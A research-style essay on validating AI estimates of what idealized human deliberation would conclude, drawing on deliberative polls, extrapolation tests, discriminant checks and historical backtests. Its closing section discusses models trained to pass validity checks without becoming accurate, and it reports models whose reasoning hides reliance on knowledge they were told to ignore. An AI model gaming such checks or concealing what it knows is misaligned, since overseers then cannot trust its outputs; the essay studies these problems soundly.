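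## Whether short real deliberations predict the idealized result

Suppose an AI passed the test just described and predicted the results of new deliberative polls well, which simulations of past polls have failed to do. Its users might conclude that it can also estimate what people would decide with full information and unlimited time. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. Repeatability: another panel from the same population would reach about the same result on the same question.
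2. Direction: real deliberation moves opinion towards the target result.
3. Extrapolation: an estimator that is accurate about a weekend of deliberation is also accurate about much longer deliberation.

If repeatability fails, the estimator may have matched a result that depended on who happened to attend or what the organizers told them. If direction fails, longer deliberation of the same kind would lead somewhere other than the target. If extrapolation fails, the estimator's record doesn't show how accurate it would be for deliberations longer than those tested. Even if each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be only 51 percent.

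### Repeating a panel on the same question

A 2002 deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, came close to repeating the same deliberation exactly. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, explains that the organizers divided 133 participants at random. Half first discussed whether towns should share property-tax revenue, then the future of the local airport. The rest took the topics in the opposite order. Everyone answered the same questions before the weekend, after the first session and at the end.

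The researchers scored opinion on revenue-sharing from −1 (full local control) to 1 (voluntary or state-encouraged sharing). The group that discussed it first moved 0.31 towards sharing, while the group discussing the airport hardly changed. When the airport group then discussed revenue-sharing, it moved 0.32. The match was less clear on a second measure, which compared voluntary or encouraged sharing with compulsory sharing. Still, two random groups responded to the same discussion in much the same way. Both groups used the same briefing materials, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have responded to materials written by someone else.

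Results have varied more between smaller panels in different places. *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) compared three Scottish citizens' juries, small panels that hear witnesses and agree on recommendations. All three considered what principles should guide decisions about wind farms, with the same facilitators and programme and mostly the same witnesses. The table shows their average opinion of wind power, on a scale from −12 to 12.

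| Jury | Local situation | Jurors | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream | No wind farm nearby or planned | 15 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Aberfeldy | Large wind farm within 10 km | 18 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Helensburgh | Wind farm in the early stages of planning | 14 | 0.4 | −8.2 |

Opinion fell by about 2 points in Coldstream and Aberfeldy, but by more than 8 in Helensburgh. The local proposal may explain part of that difference, in which case the juries accurately represented different populations. But the Helensburgh jury was also unbalanced, because most of the recruits who didn't attend were moderate supporters of wind power. The one juror who favoured wind farms reported feeling like "the only one". The study can't separate these explanations.

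An unusual group has less effect on a deliberative poll because the poll averages over many groups. But people in the same group influence one another, so their opinions are not independent. The formula for the effective number of models applies here too. Suppose 520 people deliberate in 40 groups of 13, and the final opinions of people in the same group correlate at 0.05. The variance of the average is then 1 + 12 × 0.05 = 1.6 times what it would be if opinions were independent, so the poll is as precise as a survey of 325 independent people.

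Running more groups doesn't remove the effect of anything they all share, such as a slanted briefing or an unusually persuasive expert. To measure that effect, organizers would need to brief matched panels with materials written by separate teams. Neither the New Haven poll nor the Scottish juries included this comparison.

Some evidence suggests that human moderators are not essential. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports that opinion changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions in the 2021 online poll on climate and energy, which used an automated moderator. On 22 of the 27 most polarized questions, the change differed significantly from that in a control group. But no matching panel discussed the same questions with human moderators, so the poll doesn't show whether automated and human moderation lead to the same conclusions.

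### Whether the changes last

Nobody knows the target result, so evidence that deliberation moves opinion towards it can only be indirect. One indirect sign is whether participants keep their new opinions. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the America in One Room participants again ten months after the weekend event. They combined answers to the 26 most polarized questions into a score from liberal to conservative. During the event, participants had moved left on four of the five topics and right on the economy. By the later survey, they had largely returned to their earlier positions, and the remaining change was no longer distinguishable from the control group's.

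Fishkin and colleagues argue that this reversion doesn't undermine the poll, because it is meant to record what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, people forget the arguments and go back to their usual news sources and social circles. This defence is reasonable, since idealized deliberators would not forget what they had learned. But opinions would also revert if the weekend's changes came from social pressure that ended when everyone went home, so reversion is weak evidence either way.

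A follow-up survey could help distinguish these explanations by asking participants which arguments they remember. If people who remember the arguments on both sides keep their new opinions, and those who have forgotten them return to their old ones, forgetting is the more likely cause.

A year after the weekend, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 in the control group. The researchers attribute this to greater political engagement. A weekend can apparently affect voting intentions for much longer than it affects opinions on particular policies.

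### What information and discussion each contribute

The Scottish jurors answered questionnaires at the start, after hearing the witnesses, after a break of two or three weeks, and after the final discussion. Across all three juries, the average opinion of wind power fell by 3.1 points on the day of the witnesses, hardly changed during the break, and fell by another 0.8 points on the day of the final discussion. Thompson and colleagues note that an earlier Australian jury of twelve people showed a similar pattern.

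Information alone may not have changed the jurors' minds. They also talked to one another and questioned the witnesses on the first day, and they knew they would have to defend their opinions later. In an Irish experiment that Thompson and colleagues cite, people who received only information packs changed their opinions less than people who received the same packs and deliberated.

If witnesses cause much of the change, its direction depends on who the witnesses are. Idealized deliberators might also defer to a traffic engineer about the effects of the city's charge on cars, but they would have time to check the engineer's claims and hear from others who disagreed. The Scottish jurors heard five witnesses in a day, and the researchers' field notes suggest that witnesses could influence them strongly.

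Discussion also had less effect on New Haven participants' opinions about the airport than on their opinions about revenue-sharing. In the first session, people who discussed the airport moved 0.17 towards ending its passenger service, on a scale from −1 to 1. People who discussed revenue-sharing instead also moved towards ending the service, by 0.09, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Neither group's opinion of the airport changed much after that. People had probably thought about the airport already, since the main local newspaper had published 74 articles on its expansion in the previous year, compared with seven mentions of revenue-sharing.

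Farrar and colleagues suggest that a poll may have little effect because earlier debate has already brought people close to the opinions they would hold with full information, or because poor debate has entrenched them far from those opinions. In the second case, only much longer deliberation might move them. An estimator that correctly predicts no change over a weekend could therefore be right about the idealized result in the first case and badly wrong in the second.

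### Conformity and deference to experts

A weekend in a small group might also change opinions for bad reasons. People may agree with the majority to avoid conflict, become more extreme in like-minded company, or give way to richer and better-educated participants. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues looked for these patterns in 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue, drawn from 21 deliberative polls with 372 small groups and 139 policy issues.

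| Pattern | How often it occurred | Average size on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions within the group became more alike | 59.5% of cases | Standard deviation fell by 0.013 |
| The group's average moved towards the nearer extreme | 45.4% of cases | Average moved 0.022 the other way |
| The group's average moved towards the initial view of its more advantaged members | 44.7 to 48.5% of cases, depending on the kind of advantage | At most 0.015 in either direction |

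The effects were small even though participants changed their answers by an average of 0.20. We would expect much larger effects if conformity within groups were the main cause of opinion change, so this is good evidence that it was not the main cause.

Deference to experts is harder to rule out. Suppose a persuasive expert moves everyone in every group by 0.1 in the same direction. The spread of opinion within each group stays the same. The shift takes a group towards the nearer extreme on some issues and away from it on others. Across many issues these movements can largely cancel, so all the averages in the table could be close to zero even if experts had caused the whole change.

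The findings may not apply to events that ask for a consensus, which deliberative polls do not. The Scottish juries, for example, had to agree on a joint verdict. Luskin and colleagues note that designs other than deliberative polls sometimes produce strong conformity.

### People changing places

Everyone's opinions could also move towards the average while staying in the same order. *Beyond Polarization* analyzes three Stanford deliberative events to distinguish this from a reordering of opinion. It compares the order of participants' answers before and after each event using Kendall's tau, which is the share of all pairs of participants whose order stays the same minus the share whose order reverses. If everyone moves halfway to the average, the order doesn't change and tau is 1.

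Two of the events, which Stanford ran with the company Meta, had control groups.

| Event | Deliberators | Median tau, deliberators | Median tau, control group | Questions on which deliberators had the lower tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, virtual reality, 32 countries | 6,342 | 0.248 | 0.296 | 69 of 71 |
| 2023, generative AI, 4 countries | 1,529 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 41 of 44 |

The difference was very consistent across questions but small. About 62 percent of pairs kept their order after deliberation (tau = 0.248), compared with about 65 percent when people just answered the same questions twice (tau = 0.296). Most of the reordering therefore happened even without deliberation. The extra reordering suggests that deliberation did more than pull everyone towards the average. But it could come from people responding to arguments or from less careful answers after a long event, and neither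 would show that opinion moved towards the target result.

Disagreement among the deliberators sometimes grew, which is also evidence that they weren't simply conforming. In 2022, the variance of their opinions increased on 28 of 71 questions, while the control group's increased on only two. In 2023, however, the deliberators' variance fell on 40 of 44 questions.

The third event, held in 2021, had no control group, but the researchers could link what people said in 116 small groups to how opinion changed. They had AI models rate 6,232 statements for support, justification and novelty. When a group's average statement was one point more supportive of a proposal (on a 0–2 scale), the group's opinion of it rose by an additional 1.6 points (on a 0–10 scale). Among people who hadn't spoken about the proposal, opinion rose by an additional 1.2 points. The relationship was stronger when speakers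 justified their views, but novel arguments made no clear difference.

This doesn't necessarily show that participants responded to good reasons, because the justification score measured whether statements included examples or anecdotes. It could reflect vivid stories as much as sound arguments. The researchers also warn that the results don't establish cause and effect. Participants might already have changed their minds after reading the briefing and then spoken accordingly.

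If opinion depends on what people hear in their group, a poll's result can differ greatly from that of idealized deliberation even when opinion moves in the right direction. Suppose 60 percent of people support the city's charge, and one decisive argument would reduce support to 30 percent among those who heard it. If the argument comes up in only a tenth of the groups, the poll's result will be 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 30 = 57 percent. Idealized deliberators would all hear the argument, so the target would be 30 percent. An estimator that correctly predicted 57 percent for the poll might not have accounted for the argument's importance.

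### Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

To test extrapolation, researchers need judgments from the same people after different amounts of thought. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected such judgments over a few minutes of thought to find out whether fast judgments could help an algorithm predict slow ones.

Volunteers gave the probability that a statement was true. One task involved rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Volunteers gave a fast answer within 15 seconds, could revise it during the next 60 seconds, and had another 180 seconds to reach a slow answer. In the other task, they judged claims by politicians and journalists and could search the web. They had 30, 90 and 360 seconds for the three stages.

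The dataset contained 18,577 judgments on 2,379 estimation questions and 7,974 judgments on 1,769 political statements. The researchers trained algorithms on part of it and tested them on slow judgments they had held back. In some versions, they also removed most of the slow judgments from the training data, to imitate a project that could afford only a few. These are the average squared errors in predicting people's slow answers:

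| Method | Estimation questions | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50 percent | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm, all slow judgments in the training data | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best algorithm, 97 percent of those slow judgments removed | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Predict that everyone gives the correct answer with certainty | 0.216 | 0.242 |

With most of the slow judgments removed, the best algorithms had 19 percent less error than always predicting 50 percent on the estimation questions, and 7 percent less on the political statements. The last row shows that knowing the correct answer is very different from knowing what people will conclude after a few minutes, so an AI that is excellent at finding the facts could still be poor at predicting human deliberation.

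Evans and colleagues judged their dataset inadequate, mainly because the fast and slow judgments were too similar. Slow answers were more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped. The typical volunteer also answered only about five questions per task, so real differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms to learn much about which kinds of question people find difficult.

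The algorithms were also much weaker than current language models, so their poor results are little evidence of what an AI could do now. But even a strong result would have been limited evidence for extrapolation, because the training data always included some slow judgments like those the algorithms had to predict, and an estimator of idealized deliberation has no examples of what it has to predict.

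### A trend that fits until it fails

Suppose support for the city's charge is 50 percent after one day of deliberation, 55 percent after two and 58 percent after four. Each doubling of the time adds less than the one before, first 5 points and then 3. If every further doubling adds 60 percent as much as the previous one, support after d days is

trend = 62.5 − 12.5 × 0.6^(log₂ d)

This formula matches all three observations and approaches 62.5 percent as the time increases. But suppose support would really fall to 40 percent, because evidence that takes weeks to gather shows that the charge pushes traffic into poorer districts. The following curve also matches all three observations:

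alternative = trend − 22.5 × (d − 1)(d − 2)(d − 4) / d³

The added term is zero after one, two and four days, because one of its bracketed factors is zero each time. As the time grows without limit, the term approaches −22.5.

| Days of deliberation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 50 | 55 | 58 | 59.8 | 60.9 | 62.5 |
| Alternative | 50 | 55 | 58 | 52.4 | 47.0 | 40 |

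An estimator that followed the trend would match every observed value, but its final estimate would be wrong by 22.5 points and put the majority on the wrong side. Repeating the one-, two- and four-day deliberations with more people would measure those three values more precisely, but would not help to choose between the curves. A good estimator could perhaps anticipate the fall by reasoning about traffic in poorer districts. Its success over the first four days would not show that it could, because following the trend would have worked equally well.

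### Which questions are close enough

Short deliberations are more informative about some questions than others, and three of Yudkowsky's ideas help identify those questions. Distance is how far a conclusion lies from what people would readily accept today, spread is how unpredictable the conclusion is, and muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. He called all three quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them.

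| Quantity | A poll is more informative if | A poll is less informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | People change their minds after learning a few facts they can check | The conclusion depends on years of study or evidence nobody has gathered |
| Spread | Separate panels with different briefings reach similar results | Similar panels reach very different results |
| Muddle | Participants' answers to related questions fit together | People would object to the charge if the city introduced it and to the traffic if it didn't |

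Revenue-sharing in New Haven seems to have been a short-distance question. The share of correct answers to two factual questions about it rose from 25 to 60 percent, and opinion changed most when people were learning most. An estimator that predicted this change in opinion might also predict the results of somewhat longer discussions of similar local issues.

A panel could spend a weekend discussing how much people today should sacrifice for those who will live thousands of years from now, and reach a stable majority. But its members might need to study unfamiliar moral arguments for years before they reached their final view, and that view might make little sense to them today. If an AI correctly predicted the weekend's result, that would be only weak evidence that it could predict the final one.

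Even with low spread and muddle, short deliberations can fail to predict the idealized result if the distance is large. Every panel might give the same consistent answer after a weekend because none had encountered the argument that would eventually change their minds. Distance is also the hardest of the three to judge in advance, since people can't easily tell how far they are from a conclusion they haven't reached.

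### Hiding the longest deliberations

Researchers could test extrapolation by running some deliberations for much longer than a weekend and hiding the later results from the estimator. They might choose 30 policy questions and recruit two random panels of 100 people for each, or 6,000 people in total. That is slightly fewer than took part in the 2022 Stanford event, though each person would need to spend far more time. Separate teams would write the briefings for the two panels, so comparing the panels' results would also help show how repeatable they are.

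Each panel would deliberate for 16 days, spread over several months, and answer a survey at the start and after days 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A control group would answer the same surveys without deliberating. The organizers would need to pay dropouts to complete the final survey, because otherwise its results might reflect only the most committed participants.

The estimator would receive the briefings, transcripts and survey results up to day 4, then predict the results for days 8 and 16 before those surveys took place. In one version of the test, it could also study the complete records of other questions. In a harder version, which is closer to estimating an idealized deliberation, it would see nothing from after day 4 on any question.

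The researchers should compare the estimator with two simple methods, repeating the day 4 result and extending the trend. They should also report its accuracy separately for questions on which opinion reversed direction after day 4, because a method that follows trends can do well on all the others. If opinion reverses on one question in ten, a set of 30 would include three reversals on average, with about a 4 percent chance of none. Three would be too few to measure accuracy precisely, so the researchers should deliberately include questions on which important evidence takes a long time to gather or understand.

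How much the errors grow as deliberation continues would also be informative. If the estimator missed by an average of 3 points on day 8 and 9 points on day 16, its users would have little reason to trust it for much longer deliberations. If it missed by 3 points both times, even on questions that reversed, they could reasonably rely on it for deliberations somewhat longer than 16 days, though an argument that takes a year to discover could still prove it wrong.

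## Whether the estimate tracks deliberation or something else

Deliberations that last for months are expensive, so most users will have to judge an estimator by cheaper checks. Most of these test for agreement between related answers, wordings, or models, or between a prediction and a poll. An estimator can pass all of them while reporting something other than what idealized deliberation would conclude. To find out what it is reporting, a tester has to look for cases where its answers ought to differ.

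### Two kinds of validity

Psychologists faced this problem with tests of personality and ability. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) distinguishes convergent validity, which requires measures of the same thing to agree, from discriminant validity, which requires a measure to differ from measures of other things. For example, a questionnaire on shyness should agree more closely with friends' ratings of shyness than with a questionnaire on depression. If it agrees equally well with both, it may be measuring general unhappiness.

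Campbell and Fiske's method was to measure several traits, each in several ways, and compare all the correlations. A tester can do the same with an AI, for example by estimating support for 50 policies, both today and after idealized deliberation, and making each estimate in two ways: asking a model directly and simulating residents.

| Estimates compared | Correlation across 50 policies |
|---|---|
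| Support after deliberation: direct answer and simulation | 0.80 |
| Direct answer: support after deliberation and support today | 0.95 |
| Simulation: support after deliberation and support today | 0.95 |

Despite the correlation of 0.80 between the two methods, each method's estimates of what deliberation would conclude are closer to its own estimates of present opinion than to the other method's estimates of deliberation. Some resemblance between a method's two sets of estimates is expected, since deliberation leaves many opinions unchanged. To check whether the methods agree about the effect of deliberation, the tester can subtract today's support from each estimate and correlate the predicted changes. If that correlation is near zero, the methods agree about present opinion but not about how deliberation would change it.

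Repeating a question measures reliability, while agreement between models and agreement with deliberative polls are convergent evidence. Only a few of the tests described so far are discriminant. Schröder and colleagues made small edits that changed a story's meaning and checked whether the rating changed, and Wali and Tayyab replaced a political briefing with articles on pasta and chess.

### Four things an estimator might report instead

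An estimator's answers could be consistent, stable and in agreement with those of other models, yet still reflect current majority opinion, educated opinion, a continuation of historical trends, or the views its developers trained into it. Some of these possibilities have stronger evidence than others.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' choices with people's in dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models come closer to people's choices, and models that reason at length come closer still. Since the paper counts an answer as correct if it matches human preferences, its results don't show whether these models make better moral judgments or just report majority opinion more accurately. But models often get present opinion wrong. Zerhoudi's simulated residents of 12 countries were off by about 20 points. An AI asked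 what idealized deliberation would conclude may therefore be reporting a poor estimate of present opinion, which is harder to recognize than an accurate one.

Educated opinion is easy to mistake for the result of deliberation because educated people already have some of the knowledge that deliberation is meant to supply. But they also differ from other people in income and occupation, which deliberation would not change. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million moral judgments, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. Critics objected to this narrow sample, particularly because Delphi's developers presented it as a future source of moral judgment. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) cites earlier findings that models' answers most resemble those of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and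 democratic populations. These findings don't separate education from the other four traits, so they are only weak evidence that models give educated opinion in place of what deliberation would conclude.

Daryani and colleagues' experiment is good evidence about trends. They asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, how people in 40 countries would have answered the World Values Survey in particular years between about 1999 and 2023. They plotted the answers on two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression. The models' answers shifted 83 to 92 percent of countries in roughly the right direction. But nearly every country had in fact moved towards secular values and self-expression, so a model could score well by shifting every country that way.

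To separate the two explanations, the researchers shuffled the order of each model's predicted steps. If a model's predictions captured when a country had changed, its steps should fit the real ones worse after shuffling. They clearly did for Gemini 3.6 Flash and only just did for Claude, while GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus showed no significant difference. Among the 14 countries with four surveys, where the test is more sensitive, GPT-5.5's steps also fit better in their original order. Across the six countries that had reversed direction, the four models reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 cases. The survey results were public before the models' release, so they may well have been in the training data, and future reversals should be even harder to predict.

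### Simulated people who lose their opinions

The most relevant evidence about the views trained into a model comes from simulated people who drift away from the opinions assigned to them. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss electric car subsidies for 20 rounds. After every round, each agent filled in a six-item questionnaire, and the researchers converted the answers to a score from −1 to 1.

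When the agents had firmly committed characters and did not talk to each other, all of them stayed on their assigned side in each of the five models tested. With discussion, only 60 percent of Claude Opus 5's agents stayed on their side, and their average shift from their starting score rose from 0.26 to 0.51. Agents run on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed in two separate camps with or without discussion. In panels with a wider mix of opinions, the spread among Claude Opus 5's agents fell from 0.47 to 0.14 without discussion and to 0.16 with it. Whether drift requires other speakers therefore depends on the model and on how firmly the prompt fixes the opinion.

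These figures show that agents left their assigned opinions, but not which opinions they moved towards. Jang and colleagues provide better evidence on that, citing a 2024 study by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which simulated partisans drifted towards the underlying model's stance, whichever side they were playing. This fits Jang and colleagues' own finding that simulated groups usually ended on the side most of the model's agents had initially chosen. On five of seven questions, the real population's opinion lay outside the range of these groups' results.

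A model's own stance can be hard to pin down, though. Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-6-sol their eight policy questions without giving it a character to play. It chose the same side at least 99 percent of the time on six of them. Without a character, it put adaptation to climate change ahead of the shift to clean energy 1 percent of the time, but 97 percent of its simulated Koreans did, compared with 70 percent of respondents in the human survey. Testers checking whether estimates drift towards the model's stance should therefore measure that stance both with and without characters.

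None of this evidence shows whether a stance came from the developers' deliberate training or from the text the model learned from. In either case, the model would be substituting that stance for what idealized deliberation would conclude.

### Tests that separate the substitutes from the target

A tester can check whether the estimate tracks present opinion by varying the opinion and the evidence separately. Suppose the prompt describes a fictional city, a poll on its proposed road charge, and a traffic study that the public hasn't yet read. The deliberators will read both. The tester runs four versions of the prompt in separate conversations and asks in each what share of residents would support the charge after idealized deliberation.

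| Support in the poll | Finding of the study | Estimator that reports present opinion | Estimator that responds to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | The charge moves traffic into poorer districts | 70 | 42 |
| 70 | The charge cuts traffic everywhere | 70 | 68 |
| 30 | The charge moves traffic into poorer districts | 30 | 38 |
| 30 | The charge cuts traffic everywhere | 30 | 62 |

The answer from the estimator that reports present opinion moves by 40 points when the poll changes and doesn't move when the study changes. The other estimator's answer moves by an average of 5 points when the poll changes and 25 when the study changes. A small effect from the poll is reasonable, because present opinion is some evidence of values that a traffic study can't settle. Nobody knows how large either effect should be, so the test can detect an estimator that ignores the evidence but not one that overreacts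 to it.

In another version, the model reads the study but is told that the deliberators never will. An accurate estimator should then give about the same answer whatever the study found. If the answer still changes with the study's findings, the model is estimating what people would conclude if they knew what it knows, which is not the procedure described in the prompt.

Similar tests are possible for the other substitutes:

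| Test | Result that suggests a substitute | Result that counts in the estimator's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Change the poll and the evidence separately | The estimate follows the poll: present majority opinion | It mainly follows the evidence |
| Remove graduates from the population, on a question where their interests differ from other people's | The estimate stays near graduates' present view: educated opinion | It moves towards the interests of the people who remain |
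| Reverse the direction in which opinion has been moving, but keep its present level | The estimate continues whichever trend the prompt describes: historical trends | It hardly changes |
| Train two copies of the model to hold opposite views | The copies' estimates differ about as much as their views: trained-in views | The copies give nearly the same estimate |
| Remove the discussion from a simulation | The result is the same: the simulated discussion adds nothing | The result changes on questions where discussion changes real people's minds |
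| Let only car manufacturers give evidence | The estimate is the same as for a fair procedure: some substitute, but not which one | It moves in the manufacturers' favour |

Student debt would suit the test for educated opinion. If the government cancelled student loans, graduates would gain and other taxpayers would share the cost, so full information would not remove the conflict of interest. A tester could also change the procedure so that nobody knows whether they went to university. Removing graduates from the population should change an accurate estimator's answer when people know which group they belong to, but it should make little difference when they don't, because nobody can then favour their own group.

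Another check is to compare the estimates with real deliberation. In the 21 deliberative polls that Luskin and colleagues studied, small groups moved towards the initial view of their more advantaged members slightly less than half the time. If an estimator predicted movement towards graduates' views on 80 percent of questions, the difference would need a good explanation.

For the trend test, the tester could describe two cities, one where support for the charge went from 50 to 60 to 70 percent and another where it went from 90 to 80 to 70. An estimator that continued the trends would answer about 80 and 60. The prompt should attribute the changes to people moving in and out. If support had grown because residents were learning about the charge, the trend would be evidence of what further learning would do, and an accurate estimator should use it.

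Retraining a model is the cleanest test of whether its trained-in views affect its estimates, because retraining changes the model's opinion without changing what idealized deliberation would conclude. Suppose that after retraining, one copy's own support for the charge is 80 out of 100 and another's is 20. If their estimates of deliberation are 70 and 25, the 60-point gap between their views has produced a 45-point gap between their estimates. Outside testers usually can't retrain a company's model, but they can ask it about populations with very different values and check whether all the estimates cluster around its own answer. Clustering is harder to interpret, because idealized deliberation might lead different populations to the same conclusion.

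The simulated discussions that Jang and colleagues tested would mostly fail the fifth test, since preventing agents from seeing one another's speeches made little difference to the outcome. Other tests are needed to identify what did determine it.

Models may also pass some of these tests by guessing what the tester wants, because a single striking study in a prompt is a cue to respond to it. The tester can make the purpose less obvious by placing the study in a long briefing, and can include versions with an irrelevant study, which should not change the estimate.

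Each test a model passes is evidence against one substitute. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 estimators are accurate. If 350 of the 700 inaccurate ones report present opinion, and a test fails exactly those 350, the probability that a passing estimator is accurate rises from 30 to 46 percent. If tests for all four substitutes together remove 600 of the inaccurate estimators, it rises to 75 percent. The other 100 are wrong for reasons outside the four substitutes, so more tests for those four would not find them.

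### Backtesting on past moral change

All these tests use invented cases or known opinions. A researcher could instead use real changes in moral opinion by training a model only on text from before 1930, asking it what people would conclude about a moral question after full reflection, and comparing its answer with later opinion. Financial analysts use this method, called backtesting, to try out forecasting rules on past data.

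*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to test algorithms on historical changes in values. The researchers collected text from the 13th to the 21st century, trained two models for each century, and described each model's values by its answers to questions in 19 categories. In one task, an algorithm is given the values of one century after another and has to produce a model close to the values of later centuries. The researchers compared algorithms that follow the latest values with ones that extrapolate from past changes. Under one training method, the best extrapolating algorithm scored 29.5 and the best following algorithm 23.3. Under another, the best following algorithm scored slightly higher, 31.7 to 31.3. The researchers call these results exploratory and acknowledge that their models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

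ProgressGym is also unsuitable as a test of estimators, for two reasons. All its models started from Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, so a model of the 18th century could reflect later ideas. The standard of comparison for each century is also another model's answers, not a record of what people thought.

Researchers can't remove the influence of later knowledge by telling a modern model to ignore it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to forecast events using only what was known before January 2023. For events covered in the models' training data, this instruction closed only 48 percent of the accuracy gap with events that could not have been in that data. Over 98 percent of the models' written reasoning contained no reference to later events, so it gave little sign of the problem. A model's own account of what it knows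 is no more reliable. In an example from *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), GPT-5 denied knowing an outcome and then produced the correct figure.

A backtest therefore needs a model trained without any later text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several, with cutoffs from 1875 to 1930. The largest is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text published before 1931. Even Talkie contains some later information. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that it correctly identified Franklin Roosevelt as president from 1933.

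By default, models trained on historical text tend to reproduce the opinions of their time. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) gave a period phrase about Jews to a Polish model trained on text from before 1918, and the model continued it with a hostile stereotype from the newspapers of the day. A model of historical text should do this, but the same output would be a failure if the question were what those newspapers' readers would think after full reflection. A backtest should therefore ask the model two questions about each issue: what people thought at the time, and what they would have concluded after reflection. If the two answers are always the same, the model is reporting the opinion of its day.

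Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, came close to asking the second question. They had Talkie judge 12 contested issues adapted from old opinion surveys, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job if her husband can support her. Because they were studying how talking to Talkie affects people today, they asked for its own verdict rather than the result of reflection. But some participants noticed that it endorsed equality in general and then judged particular groups unequally. Reflection might be expected to find and resolve such a contradiction, so text from before 1930 may contain some of what a good estimator would need to predict later changes.

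Talkie is much weaker than current models, so failing the backtest might show only that it reasons badly. Its developers also released a model of the same design trained on modern web text. A researcher could ask both models present-day questions with known answers about how arguments change people's minds. If the modern model also did badly, Talkie's failure would be little evidence about stronger estimators.

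### Whether later opinion is a fair standard

The main objection to backtesting is that later opinion is not the verdict of idealized deliberation. Opinion also changes because of wars, new technology, rising incomes and propaganda, and people today may be wrong about many things. An estimate could therefore disagree with later opinion and still be right.

This is a good reason not to treat the score as a measure of accuracy, but some failures would still be informative. Suppose a model trained on text from before 1800 estimates that fully informed people, with unlimited time and everyone affected taking part, would endorse slavery. Either the estimate is wrong, or idealized deliberation would endorse slavery. Anyone who finds the second possibility incredible should conclude that the estimator failed, while accepting it would be a reason to stop using idealized deliberation as a guide. The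 argument works only for reversals of moral opinion that almost everyone now accepts, so it can't be used to score estimates on questions still in dispute.

Success is weaker evidence, because several bad methods would also succeed. An estimator that always predicted a reversal would get a perfect score on 20 issues where opinion reversed. Adding 20 issues where opinion didn't reverse, such as whether parents should care for their children, would lower its score to 50 percent. A model trained on text up to 1860 could predict the end of American slavery by continuing a trend, since Britain had abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s.

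The most useful cases are ones where the substitutes would give the wrong answer. In the 1920s, many educated people supported eugenics, including the forced sterilization of people they considered unfit, and American states had been passing laws to allow it. If a model trained on text from before 1930 reported educated opinion or followed the trend, it would predict that reflection would endorse forced sterilization, which most people later condemned. If the model estimated that reflection would reject forced sterilization but accept married women's paid work, neither substitute would easily explain both answers.

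There are few such cases, and they are not independent. Changes in opinion about women's votes, jobs and property, for example, had many of the same causes. Researchers also choose the cases with hindsight, so they should fix the list and the scoring before they see the model's answers.

### Training models to pass the checks

A developer who has a useful check will be tempted to train on it. Whether this makes the check less useful depends on how training changes the pass rates of accurate and inaccurate estimators. Suppose that, before training, 95 percent of 300 accurate estimators and 40 percent of 700 inaccurate ones pass the check. Then 285 of the 565 that pass are accurate, or about 50 percent.

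Now suppose developers train all 1,000 to pass. The training makes 50 of the inaccurate estimators accurate, and teaches 600 of the other 650 to pass without becoming accurate. All 350 accurate estimators pass, so 350 of the 950 that pass are accurate, or about 37 percent. The training did increase the number of accurate estimators from 300 to 350, but passing is now weaker evidence of accuracy. A user who judged the training by the pass rate, which rises from 57 to 95 percent, would greatly overestimate the improvement.

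De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found a similar gap between a check and what it is meant to indicate. They had a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels, and rewarded it for arguments that the model itself judged to be better. They hoped that a model that argues well would also judge well. These are some of the results on separate tests:

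| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The training would have seemed to work to anyone who checked only whether verdicts stayed the same when the options were reordered. The researchers hadn't rewarded that stability directly, so it was a side effect of rewarding what looked like good argument. Stability was also easy to produce without training. When the researchers put four chosen examples in the original model's prompt, reversing the options changed only 2.1 percent of verdicts, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29 percent of cases.

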